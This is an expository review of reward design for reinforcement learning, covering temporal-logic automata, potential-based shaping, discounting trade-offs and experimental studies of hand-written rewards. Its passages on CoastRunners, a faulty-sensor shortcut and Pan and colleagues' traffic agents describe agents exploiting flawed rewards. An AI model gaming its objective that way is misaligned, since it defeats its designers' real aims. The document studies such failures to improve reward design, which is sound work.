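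*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) adds distances in the environment. Each transition in its automaton has a condition on measured quantities, such as $x \ge 4$. The agent earns a fixed reward $d_{\max}$ for reaching the accepting state, which means the task is complete. Without discounting, the expected return is $d_{\max}$ times the probability of success, so the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to succeed.

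To guide the agent, they compute a distance $D(s, q)$ from environment state $s$ and automaton state $q$ to completion:

1. For each transition that makes progress, find the distance from the agent to the nearest place that satisfies its condition.
2. Add an estimate of the distance from that region to the next one, and so on until the accepting state.
3. Take the route with the smallest total.

The shaped reward subtracts the change in this distance:

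$$\hat R = R - \big(D(s', q') - D(s, q)\big)$$

This is shaping with a potential of $-D$ and no discounting. In the corridor, the construction automatically produces the whole-route potential, without the misleading drop.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on four grid tasks in which one move in ten slipped to the side. They compared their reward with the sparse reward alone, with an earlier potential that depended only on the automaton state, and, on the two smaller tasks, with a robustness-based method. At intervals they ran each policy 100 times and counted the successes. They repeated the training five times.

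| Task | Grid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region within 15 steps | 6 × 6 | The new reward reached a success rate of 1.0 sooner than the others |
| Visit two regions repeatedly | 4 × 4 | The automaton-only potential did poorly |
| Visit $A$, $B$ and $C$ in order | 25 × 25 | Only the new reward led to useful learning in 50,000 training runs |
| Visit $A$, $B$, $D$ or $C$, $D$ | 16 × 16 | The new reward and the sparse reward did well, but the automaton-only potential did poorly |

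The paper gives only the success rate of 1.0 as a number and shows the others as curves. The comparison with the automaton-only potential is especially useful because that reward also has the form the theorem requires. It shows that a potential can leave the best policy unchanged and still send the learner in the wrong direction. On the ordered task, the automaton-only reward gave no guidance between regions, so it did no better than the sparse reward. On the last task, it favoured the route through $C$, which had fewer stages but was much harder because of obstacles.

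The guarantee for the new reward also has a gap. The formula still applies when a run times out, so the agent loses more if it finishes farther from completion. Suppose success earns 48, and one route succeeds in 60 per cent of runs but otherwise ends 50 steps short. Another succeeds in 55 per cent and otherwise ends 5 steps short. Leaving out the starting distance, which is the same for both, the average return is about 9 for the first route and 24 for the second. The shaped reward is therefore higher for the route that is less likely to succeed. Treating the distance as zero at a timeout would fix this.

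*PlatoLTL* (2026) also combines the environment state and the automaton state in one potential, but uses the discounted formula. It measures progress towards the next condition by robustness. It follows sequences of subgoals, each with things to reach and things to avoid. It is meant for tasks such as robotic manipulation, where an agent exploring without guidance might never complete a single subgoal.

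### Potentials for ranked requirements

Some tasks have requirements that differ in importance. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety first, then a single target, then comfort. For a self-driving car, safety means not hitting the walls, the target is to finish a lap, and comfort includes smooth steering and staying near the centre of the track.

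Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in the current state. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others can take values in between. The potential adds up the scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of all the more important requirements. With one safety requirement scoring $b$, a target scoring $c$, and comfort scores $k_1, \ldots, k_m$, it is

$$\Psi = b + b\,c + b\,c\,(k_1 + \cdots + k_m).$$

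Halfway round the lap, a safe car that meets all five comfort requirements has a potential of $1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4$. If it hits a wall, $b$ becomes 0 and the whole potential falls to 0, so comfort can't make up for a crash.

Berducci and colleagues compared this with rewards written by experts for each environment, an equally weighted sum of the requirements, and the robustness reward of Li and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of test runs that met both the safety and the target requirements:

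| Task | Hierarchical potential | Expert reward | Equal weights | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 73 | 74 | 69 | 32 |
| Following another car | 99 | 97 | 73 | 12 |
| Landing near an obstacle | 91 | 72 | 91 | 0 |
| Walking on flat ground | 96 | 99 | 40 | 45 |
| Walking on rough ground | 85 | 29 | 3 | 0 |

The hierarchical potential was the best or close to the best on every task. The expert reward had trouble only on rough ground and, to a lesser extent, in the landing task, while each of the other rewards failed badly on at least one task. Berducci and colleagues also drove small real race cars with policies trained in simulation. The success rate on the driving task fell to 33 per cent when a run also had to meet the comfort requirements. Adding comfort to the reward made the car's control much smoother, but the car stayed above the minimum speed only 48 per cent of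 the time, down from 89 per cent.

These experiments show that a potential can handle priorities. They provide less evidence about order, because the requirements apply throughout the run and none has to be completed before another. The theorem also does not fully cover the training, because Berducci and colleagues use the undiscounted difference $\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$ and claim the guarantee for undiscounted returns, but their appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99. The mismatch is much smaller than in the corridor example, and the results show no sign that it caused harm.

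### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem says that shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward, even if that reward contains a mistake. With the faulty sensor that reports $A$ in cell 8, the robot can enter $B$ on the fifth move, for a base return of 0.81 instead of 0.44. A correct shaping reward adds 7 to the return of both plans, so the shortcut remains the best policy, and the shaping may only help the robot find it sooner. In CoastRunners, the points for hitting targets were the base reward, so no potential could have made finishing the race the better plan.

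A designer therefore has to decide what belongs in the base reward before applying the theorem. If the base reward contains a hand-written bonus for each stage, potential-based shaping will preserve whatever shortcuts those bonuses create. Shaping can replace the bonuses only if the designer removes them and leaves a base reward that rewards the mission itself.

The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as starting an unshaped learner with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The two learners make the same updates throughout and, for a broad class of policies, behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is, and learning takes longer if the agent has to correct a bad guess.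 Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because the initial estimates can't include later changes.

Shaping can greatly reduce the number of training episodes needed for long tasks. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested its method on a task with three sequential steps, with and without a shaping reward that guided the agent through the automaton. With shaping, the method converged in 75 training episodes. After 75 episodes without shaping, the average probability of satisfying the task was only 5.67 per cent. The agent trained without shaping eventually reached a similar maximum, but needed many more episodes.

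## Why does the difficulty grow with the mission?

A longer mission has more stages to record, and an agent is less likely to complete it by chance. Discounting also becomes a bigger problem, because it can favour a fast but unreliable route on every leg. These difficulties affect any reward, even one that only gives 1 for completing the mission. Hand-written rewards for intermediate steps are also hard to set, because the right size for each depends on the others and on the environment.

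### How many stages a mission needs

Two histories need separate stages if some continuation would complete the mission after one but not the other. The corridor's stages therefore have to record the visit to $A$.

By this test, $n$ steps in a fixed order need $n+1$ stages, because a stage only has to record how many steps the agent has completed. If the steps can come in any order, the stage has to record which steps are complete, so the task needs $2^n$ stages, one for each possible set of completed steps. For example, a robot might have collected the red and blue boxes in one history and the red and green boxes in another. These histories need different stages because if the robot then collects every box except red and blue, it completes the task in the first history but still lacks the blue box in the second.

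| Steps | Stages, fixed order | Stages, any order | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

Each added requirement multiplies the number of situations a robot may have to tell apart. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) describes a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, visit all the rooms on a ward in a given order, and answer patients' requests in time. Suppose the robot needs 9 values to record the hours since the last pill, 10 for the next room, and 2 for each of four patients to record whether they have made a request. The designer can write these as separate records with 27 values in total. But the robot's best next move may depend on all the records together, and they have $9 \times 10 \times 2^4 = 1{,}440$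 combinations. A fifth patient adds only two values to the records but doubles the number of combinations.

Deadlines multiply the number of states again, though less severely, because the number grows only in proportion to the length of the run. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a robot visits three places in turn, with the same time limit for each. Without a clock, the environment and task together had 154 states, whatever the limit. With limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps, whole runs lasted 62, 92 and 122 steps, and adding a clock produced 9,548, 14,168 and 18,788 states.

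In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) tested how learning methods cope with steps that can be done in any order. In one task, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect between two and eight boxes and take them to a station. With more than five boxes, ordinary reward machines did not fit in memory. Some of this growth was avoidable, because the automatic translation that produced the machines can create several copies of equivalent stages. The counterfactual method of Toro Icarte and colleagues also took exponentially longer as the number of boxes grew, because it generates experiences for each stage.

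Levina and colleagues' method merges equivalent stages and learns one policy for each box instead of one for each stage. The robot uses a separate table of estimates to help choose which box to collect next. The table can still become large, but each update changes only one number. Running time grew in proportion to the number of boxes, and the robot learned an optimal policy even with eight boxes.

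More stages also give a designer more places to make a mistake. A reward machine for $n$ unordered steps has $n2^{n-1}$ transitions that complete a step, and Levina and colleagues call writing such large machines "tedious and error-prone". Suppose the designer has a 1 per cent chance of getting each transition wrong, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is then 95 per cent for five ordered steps, which need five transitions, but only 45 per cent for five unordered steps, which need 80.

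A short program could avoid these slips, which come from writing the transitions by hand, but it would not reduce the number of stages or correct a faulty sensor. If the sensor for each step works in 98 per cent of runs, the record of a ten-step mission is correct in only 82 per cent, even when the machine has no mistakes.

### The size of automata built from formulas

A designer can also write the mission in LTL and have a program build the automaton. The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that the events so far lead to exactly one stage, since otherwise the reward would be ambiguous. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the length $n$ of the formula:

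$$2^{2^{O(n)}}$$

The notation $O(n)$ hides a constant factor. If the size were exactly $2^{2^n}$, a formula of length 3 would need 256 states and one of length 5 would need about 4.3 billion.

*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gives the sizes of different kinds of automata. The size of a nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several possibilities at once, is exponential in the length of the formula. Making it deterministic can add a second exponential, because each new state has to represent a set of possibilities.

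For example, suppose the robot must be at $A$ exactly ten moves before the run ends, and the length of the run is not known in advance. A nondeterministic automaton can guess, on a visit to $A$, that ten moves remain and then count them, which takes 12 states. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to track whether the robot was at $A$ at each of the last 11 moments, which takes $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states.

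Some formulas need doubly exponentially large automata, so better translation programs cannot avoid the bound in every case. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) cites a lower bound of this form. The problem remains even when LTL is limited to finite runs, according to *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024). *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) uses automata with limited nondeterminism, which are only exponential in size for one part of LTL but almost as large as deterministic ones for the rest.

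The corridor is far from these worst cases. An ordered visit to $n$ locations needs only $n+1$ stages, plus one for failure. Programs can also efficiently reduce a deterministic automaton for finite runs to its smallest equivalent (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*). This removes duplicate stages but keeps those the mission needs.

The program may not have to build the whole automaton in advance. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* describes a method that constructs and solves the automaton at the same time. Thiébaux and colleagues' planner similarly creates stages only as its search reaches them. Both approaches help most when much of what might happen is irrelevant to a good plan.

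### Finding the reward by chance

With a sparse reward, the agent has to complete the mission once before it can learn from the reward. If its early, nearly random behaviour completes each step with probability $p$, and the steps are roughly independent, it completes all $n$ steps with probability of about $p^n$. In the corridor, a random robot reaches $A$ before $B$ in 30 per cent of runs. If $p = 0.3$, the agent needs about 410 runs on average to complete a five-step mission once, and about 170,000 to complete a ten-step one.

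Rewarding each step makes the task look much easier. If the agent could repeat each step reliably after completing it once, it would need only about 24 runs on average to complete all ten. Real agents learn more slowly, but the comparison shows why designers add intermediate rewards despite the shortcuts they can create.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) shows that when the intermediate states form a single one-way path, rewards for reaching them greatly reduce the computation needed to find a successful policy, and the agent still takes the shortest route. When there are several possible paths, the agent generally goes to the nearest rewarded state instead of following the shortest route to the final goal. It can still find the shortest route with more computation if the intermediate and final rewards are suitably sized.

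Exploration is a problem for any sparse reward, and another way to deal with it is to leave the reward alone and improve how the agent explores. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) notes that most methods for temporal-logic tasks explore at random, although the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the complexity of the task. It also warns that adding rewards may undermine the correctness of the learned policy. Its method uses the logical structure of the task to choose what to explore, and it needed less experience than random exploration and two standard alternatives.

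### Discounting and reliability

Even an agent that explores perfectly may learn the wrong route if the return discounts later rewards. Suppose each leg of a mission has two routes. The fast one takes 10 moves and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while the slow one takes 20 moves and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Failing any leg ends the run, and the only reward is 1 for completing the mission.

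With a discount factor of 0.95, the fast route has the higher expected return on a single leg, by a factor of

$$\frac{0.80}{0.95 \times 0.95^{10}} \approx 1.4.$$

The first 0.95 in the denominator is the slow route's chance of success, and the second is the discount factor. Over five such legs, the advantage grows to $1.4065^5 \approx 5.5$. But the agent completes all five legs in 33 per cent of runs on the fast routes, compared with 77 per cent on the slow ones.

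| Legs | Success on fast routes | Success on slow routes | Return from fast routes divided by return from slow ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 5.5 |

The two routes tie at a discount factor of about 0.983, regardless of the number of legs. Below that value, the agent prefers the fast routes on both short and long missions, but on a long mission this preference causes many more runs to fail. Raising the discount factor above 0.983 makes the agent prefer the slow routes, but it also makes collecting a bonus repeatedly more attractive.

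When a mission repeats indefinitely, raising the discount factor may not help. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) gives an example with two actions. One is certain to satisfy the task but earns a reward only every other step. The other earns a reward every step with probability $\alpha$, but otherwise leads to a dead end. As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent chooses by average reward, which is $1/2$ for the safe action and $\alpha$ for the risky one, so it picks the risky action whenever $\alpha$ is above $1/2$.

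The paper's solution, called eventual discounting, reduces the reward with each rewarded visit but not with the time between visits. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses a version of the same example in which the risky action succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The safe action is still better under eventual discounting. If the five-leg mission had no discount between start and completion, the expected return would equal the probability of success. The agent would then prefer the slow routes, but it would have no reason to choose the faster of two equally reliable routes.

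This conflict affects even a discounted completion reward whose designer has specified the mission correctly, so hand-writing is not its cause. Potential-based shaping cannot fix it, because shaping preserves the base reward's ranking of policies.

### How intermediate rewards depend on each other

Hand-written rewards have a further problem when a designer extends the corridor. With a penalty equal to the robot's distance from its current goal, the bonus at $A$ had to be more than 27.5 to stop the robot stalling next to $A$. The extended mission adds a third goal, $C$, ten cells beyond $B$, which the robot must reach after $B$.

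The robot now needs a bonus at $B$ too, because entering $B$ starts another ten-cell leg. The discounted penalties total 47.5 for that leg and 20 for waiting next to $B$, so the bonus at $B$ must exceed 27.5. With a bonus just above 27.5, entering $B$ has a net penalty of about 20.

This later penalty also affects the robot's choice at $A$. The robot reaches $B$ ten moves after $A$, so the penalty of 20 is discounted to $0.95^{10} \times 20 \approx 12.0$. Going on from $A$ therefore brings a total penalty of $47.5 + 12.0 = 59.5$, while waiting next to $A$ still brings 20. The bonus at $A$ now has to exceed about 39.5, although nothing between $A$ and $B$ has changed.

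The bonus from the shorter mission cannot be reused in the longer one. A bonus of 28 at both $A$ and $B$ is just large enough when one leg of the mission remains. But entering $A$ now brings a net loss of about 31, so a change at the end of the mission makes the robot fail at the beginning, stopping before $A$.

If $x$ is the bonus at $B$, and it is large enough to make the robot enter $B$, the bonus needed at $A$ is

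$$47.5 - 20 + 0.599(47.5 - x) \approx 56.0 - 0.599x.$$

Each extra point at $B$ therefore reduces the bonus needed at $A$ by about 0.6. With a bonus of 40 at $B$, for example, the bonus at $A$ only has to exceed about 32.0. A designer cannot judge whether the bonus at $A$ is large enough without knowing the bonus at $B$.

The required bonus levels off as goals are added. With a fourth goal, the smallest workable bonuses are about 39.5 at both $A$ and $B$, and 27.5 at $C$. If every goal except the last has the same bonus, that bonus must exceed 27.5 with one later leg, 35.0 with two and 37.3 with three, and this threshold approaches 39.5 for very long missions. Discounting limits the effect of distant legs when all the legs have the same length.

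A higher discount factor makes those later legs matter more. At 0.99, the two-goal mission needed no bonus at $A$. Once $C$ is added, the total discounted penalty is 101.7 for going on from $A$ and 100 for waiting, so the robot stalls again.

In this example, the designer could tune each bonus just once by starting at the end, because the bonus at $B$ does not depend on the one at $A$. However, a designer who builds and tests a mission from the beginning will have to revisit earlier bonuses whenever a later leg changes. If the robot can collect a bonus repeatedly, later rewards also depend on earlier ones, because a larger bonus at $A$ requires a larger reward at $B$ to draw the robot away.

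The final reward can also become too small compared with the rewards that precede it. In a task from *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent has to pass through a door, collect a key, open a second door and reach a goal. It receives rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for these steps. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always completes the first three steps but never reaches the goal earns 6 per run, which is more than the average of 5.5 for an agent that completes the whole task in 55 per cent of runs and achieves nothing in the rest.

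Continuing the pattern to ten steps makes this worse, because the last step would then provide only 18 per cent of the total reward. An agent that always stopped after nine steps would earn 45, while one that completed all ten in 80 per cent of runs and achieved nothing in the others would average 44. As steps are added, the sum of the earlier rewards grows faster than the last reward, so the increasing rewards favour completion less than they appear to.

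The stages can also depend on each other physically. Levina and colleagues' agents sometimes had to slow down before completing one stage to start the next one well. With a fixed reward of 1 for each stage, the agents learned worse overall policies than when the reward also depended on the length of the whole run.

A reward given only for completing the mission has no intermediate bonuses to balance against each other. Potential-based shaping also avoids the problem, because its intermediate rewards cancel out no matter how many goals there are. The dependence between bonuses therefore comes from adding hand-written rewards that do not cancel out. Li and colleagues report a similar difficulty in their robot experiments, where the hand-written comparison reward depended heavily on the relative sizes of its three coefficients.

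### How rewards depend on the environment

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that rewards that work for a task in one environment may not work in another, because the right values can change with the environment's probabilities. They therefore propose specifying the task in GLTL, a variant of LTL, instead of choosing reward values directly.

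For example, suppose the robot in the corridor can get from $A$ to $B$ in 10 moves over a slippery floor or in 20 moves by a safe detour. On the short route, it has probability $p$ of falling on the tenth move, which ends the run. The designer wants the robot to complete as many missions as possible, so it should always take the detour. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching $B$ and a penalty of $c$ for falling.

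With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot prefers the safe route only if

$$c > \frac{0.401}{p} - 1.$$

| Chance of falling | Penalty needed for the robot to take the safe route |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than 1.0 |
| 5% | more than 7.0 |
| 1% | more than 39.1 |

A penalty of 2 therefore works when the floor is very slippery but fails when the risk drops to 5 per cent. No fixed penalty gives the intended behaviour for every positive risk, because the required penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

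A designer might reasonably accept a risk of up to 10 per cent to save ten moves. With the penalty set at 3, the robot will take the short route only when the risk is below that level. But this threshold also depends on the length of the detour, so the penalty alone does not fix the limit on risk. If the safe route takes 15 moves instead of 20, the same penalty makes the robot refuse any risk above 5.7 per cent.

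Writing the mission as a formula removes the need to choose this penalty, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh speed against reliability. Littman and colleagues describe earlier logics that discount "eventually", so satisfying it later counts for less and the preference for speed becomes part of the specification.

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) look for numerical rewards that work across environments without having to know their probabilities. They consider tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. One policy dominates another if, at every time limit, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with at least one strict improvement. A good reward should not lead the agent to a dominated policy.

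Putting the rewards in a sensible order is not enough to ensure this. In a test on a small grid with a goal and lava, 90.5 per cent of 1,000 random rewards led to dominated policies, even though lava was always worst and the goal always best. One reward that failed gave $-1$ for lava, $-0.9$ for ordinary cells and 0 for the goal.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the following condition is enough to avoid dominated policies, provided that goals and obstacles are permanent once the agent reaches them:

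$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the return from staying in ordinary states forever. The condition makes reaching the goal better than that, and hitting an obstacle worse. This condition does not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, but the designer still has to decide which states are goals and which are obstacles.

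The guarantee does not settle some important choices. In the earlier example with two routes, an agent on the fast route is more likely to have arrived after 10 moves, but one on the slow route is more likely to have arrived after 20. Neither route dominates the other, so the guarantee allows either. A designer who cares mainly about reliability has to impose that preference in some other way.

For missions with several levels of progress, Zhou and colleagues divide the states into tiers and give every state in a tier the same reward. The required differences in reward grow by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ with each tier down, which is 20 with a discount factor of 0.95. In the version they use for their experiments, the top tier has a reward of 0 and the next has a small penalty $\delta$. At this discount factor, the penalties further down are $21\delta$, $421\delta$, $8{,}421\delta$ and,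 for the lowest of six tiers, $168{,}421\delta$.

Such large differences can cause numerical problems. Deep learning methods often rescale rewards to keep training stable, and if the lowest of these six tiers becomes $-1$, the second-best becomes about $-0.000006$. The learner may then barely distinguish the second-best tier from the top one. In Zhou and colleagues' image-based tests, more tiers made learning faster in an empty room and generally helped in a task with a key and a door. In a grid of four connected rooms, performance was best with five tiers and declined with seven and nine. They think the rescaling caused the decline.

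## How well do hand-written rewards perform in experiments?

Hand-written rewards have helped agents beat the world champions at a video game, yet most experts in one study wrote a faulty reward for a task on a small grid. Hand-written rewards did poorly in the few direct tests on ordered tasks, but those tests were small.

### Reaching goals and placing toast

Li and colleagues ran an early comparison between hand-written rewards and the robustness of a temporal-logic formula. They began with a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. They wrote two rewards for this task by hand, one discrete and one continuous:

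$$r_{\text{discrete}} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } d_g \le 0.2 \\ -2 & \text{inside an obstacle} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad r_{\text{continuous}} = -c_1 d_g + c_2\,(d_{o_1} + d_{o_2})$$

Here $d_g$ is the distance from the tip of the arm to the goal, $d_{o_1}$ and $d_{o_2}$ are the tip's distances to the two obstacles, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. The continuous reward needs careful weighting even for this simple task. Moving one unit away from the goal lowers the reward by $c_1$ but can raise it by $c_2$ for each obstacle, so the goal is sure to be the best place to stop only if $c_1$ is at least $2c_2$. But if $c_2$ is too small, the reward does little to steer the arm around an obstacle in its way. Li and colleagues tried a grid of weights and reported the best result.

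In their next task, the arm had to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order, with three obstacles to avoid. The discrete reward gave 5 for visiting the goals in the right order, $-5$ for the wrong order and $-2$ inside an obstacle. The continuous reward was

$$r_{\text{continuous}} = -c_1 d_{\text{next}} + c_2\,(d_j + d_k) + c_3\,(d_{o_1} + d_{o_2} + d_{o_3}),$$

where $d_{\text{next}}$ is the distance to the next goal and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the distances to the other two, which the arm should avoid for now. A record of visited goals determined which goal was next.

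This reward has the same weakness as the distance penalty that made the corridor robot stall. When the arm reaches red, green becomes the next goal and red becomes one to avoid, so the reward immediately drops by about $c_1 + c_2$ times the distance to green. If the obstacle term is the same in both places, going on to wait just outside green earns more per step than waiting just outside red only if green is farther from blue than red is, a condition unrelated to the task. The paper does not examine whether the arm stalled for this reason.

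Li and colleagues trained each policy with four random seeds, using runs of 200 steps for the single goal and 500 for the three ordered goals. The policy had separate settings for each time step, so it could act differently when it returned to the same place. The tuned continuous reward did about as well as the formula-based one on the single goal but much worse on the ordered goals. The discrete reward produced no useful policy on the ordered goals because the arm so rarely earned it. The hand-written rewards did only slightly better with a learning method that used the reward at each step.

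The last task used a real Baxter robot, which had to put a piece of bread into a toaster. Li and colleagues wrote this reward for comparison:

$$r_t = -c_1 d_{\text{slot}} + c_2 d_{\text{toaster}} - \begin{cases} c_3\,|p| & \text{before the gripper first comes within 3 cm of the slot} \\ c_3\,|100 - p| & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The gripper position $p$ runs from 0 (fully closed) to 100 (fully open), so the reward encourages the robot to hold the bread until it reaches the slot and then let go. The terms are on very different scales. If distances are in metres and all the weights are equal, having the gripper fully open too early is penalised as much as being 100 metres from the slot. The reward also encourages the robot to approach the slot while keeping away from the toaster that contains it. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical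 robot was not feasible.

Training took 80 updates, each based on ten attempts of about six seconds. The policy trained with the formula succeeded in all 10 trials, while the one trained with the hand-written reward failed because it had not learned when to open the gripper.

The difference on the robot is clear, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The ten trials tested one policy from each reward, so they provide little evidence of how often training would succeed. Four seeds are also few for the simulated tasks. Li and colleagues wrote the rewards they compared their method against, and they left out potential-based shaping, although they discuss it in the same paper. In simulation, they scored every policy by the formula's robustness, which only the formula-based policies had been trained to maximise. A success rate would have been a fairer measure, because robustness also favours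 policies that succeed by a wide margin.

The formula-based reward needed some hand-tuning too. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper measurements to a range similar to that of the distances, because otherwise one part of the formula could have dominated training.

### What experts do with an hour

Booth and colleagues asked 30 other people to design the rewards, which avoided the problem of researchers writing their own baselines. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and received an extra $10 if the resulting agent was among the ten best.

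The agent moved around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it could not eat while thirsty. At each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, so it had to keep returning to the water. The designers had to choose only four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

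Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if its optimal policy scored as well as the best policy for the true score. Overall, 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward that was invalid for at least one placement of the food and water. Distance made a large difference:

| Grid | Steps between food and water | Valid rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 15 of 18 |
| 4 × 4 | 9 | 10 of 18 |
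| 6 × 6 | 5 | 10 of 12 |
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 4 of 12 |

One participant on the smaller grid chose a reward of $-0.05$ for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being just one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes for food and turns back whenever it becomes thirsty averages 0.62 per step if the food is three steps away and 0.39 if it is nine steps away. At nine steps, the agent therefore earns more by staying at the water and never eating.

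The designers' comments suggest why this happened. Most (83 per cent) chose numbers by judging how good each situation was on its own. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would be in each situation. Nearly all (97 per cent) added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Trial and error also led designers to discard better rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with all the rewards written by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout. They used three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an abandoned reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 over the course of training and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

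In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 combinations of the four numbers with different discount factors. The rankings at 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Two randomly chosen combinations kept the same order about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores covered the whole of training, so they reflected how quickly the agent learned as well as what it learned.

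The study covered one small task and a short design session, and professional teams usually have more time. But the designers knew exactly how the agent would be scored and had only four numbers to set, so their task was simpler than most real ones.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined rewards from 19 published papers on driving, so the designers had not been working under a time limit. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the authors. For nine of these, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return.

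The other two scored the crash below staying parked, but still made driving worthwhile at a high risk of crashing. Knox and colleagues calculated the distance per collision at which driving and staying parked would score equally. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

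In the earlier example, the reward is 10 for a completed drive, $-10$ for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If the drive is 10 kilometres long and a crash comes halfway, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 15 kilometres. To raise that threshold to 100,000 kilometres, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100,000. An agent that crashes often early in training would probably respond to such a penalty by refusing to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller penalty as explicit shaping and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

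All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the rewards from the driving papers. They think trial and error may be the reason, because a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. Trial and error is less likely to reveal that a reward weighs rare risks badly, or that it has a flaw the current agent isn't good enough to exploit.

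### When agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens to flawed rewards when agents become more capable. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated environments and compared each with a true reward. Some gave part of the task too little weight, while others measured the wrong thing or only part of the area that mattered. They made the agents more capable mainly by increasing the size of their neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

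| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell with larger networks | Fall came with a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep journeys short and driving smooth, but the flawed reward used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disturbance to the traffic, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never joined them.

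A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, even for policies that exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tested several methods for detecting bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's, and each did poorly on at least one task.

More capable agents did not always cause harm. One Riverraid reward favored surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible. Larger networks earned more of this reward and also scored more points in the game, because the plane passed more checkpoints. With another Riverraid reward, which put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward fell after enough training.

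Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, and their policies counted as worse only because the true reward measured the cost of treatment. None of the tasks was a sequence of required steps.

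### Where hand-written rewards have worked

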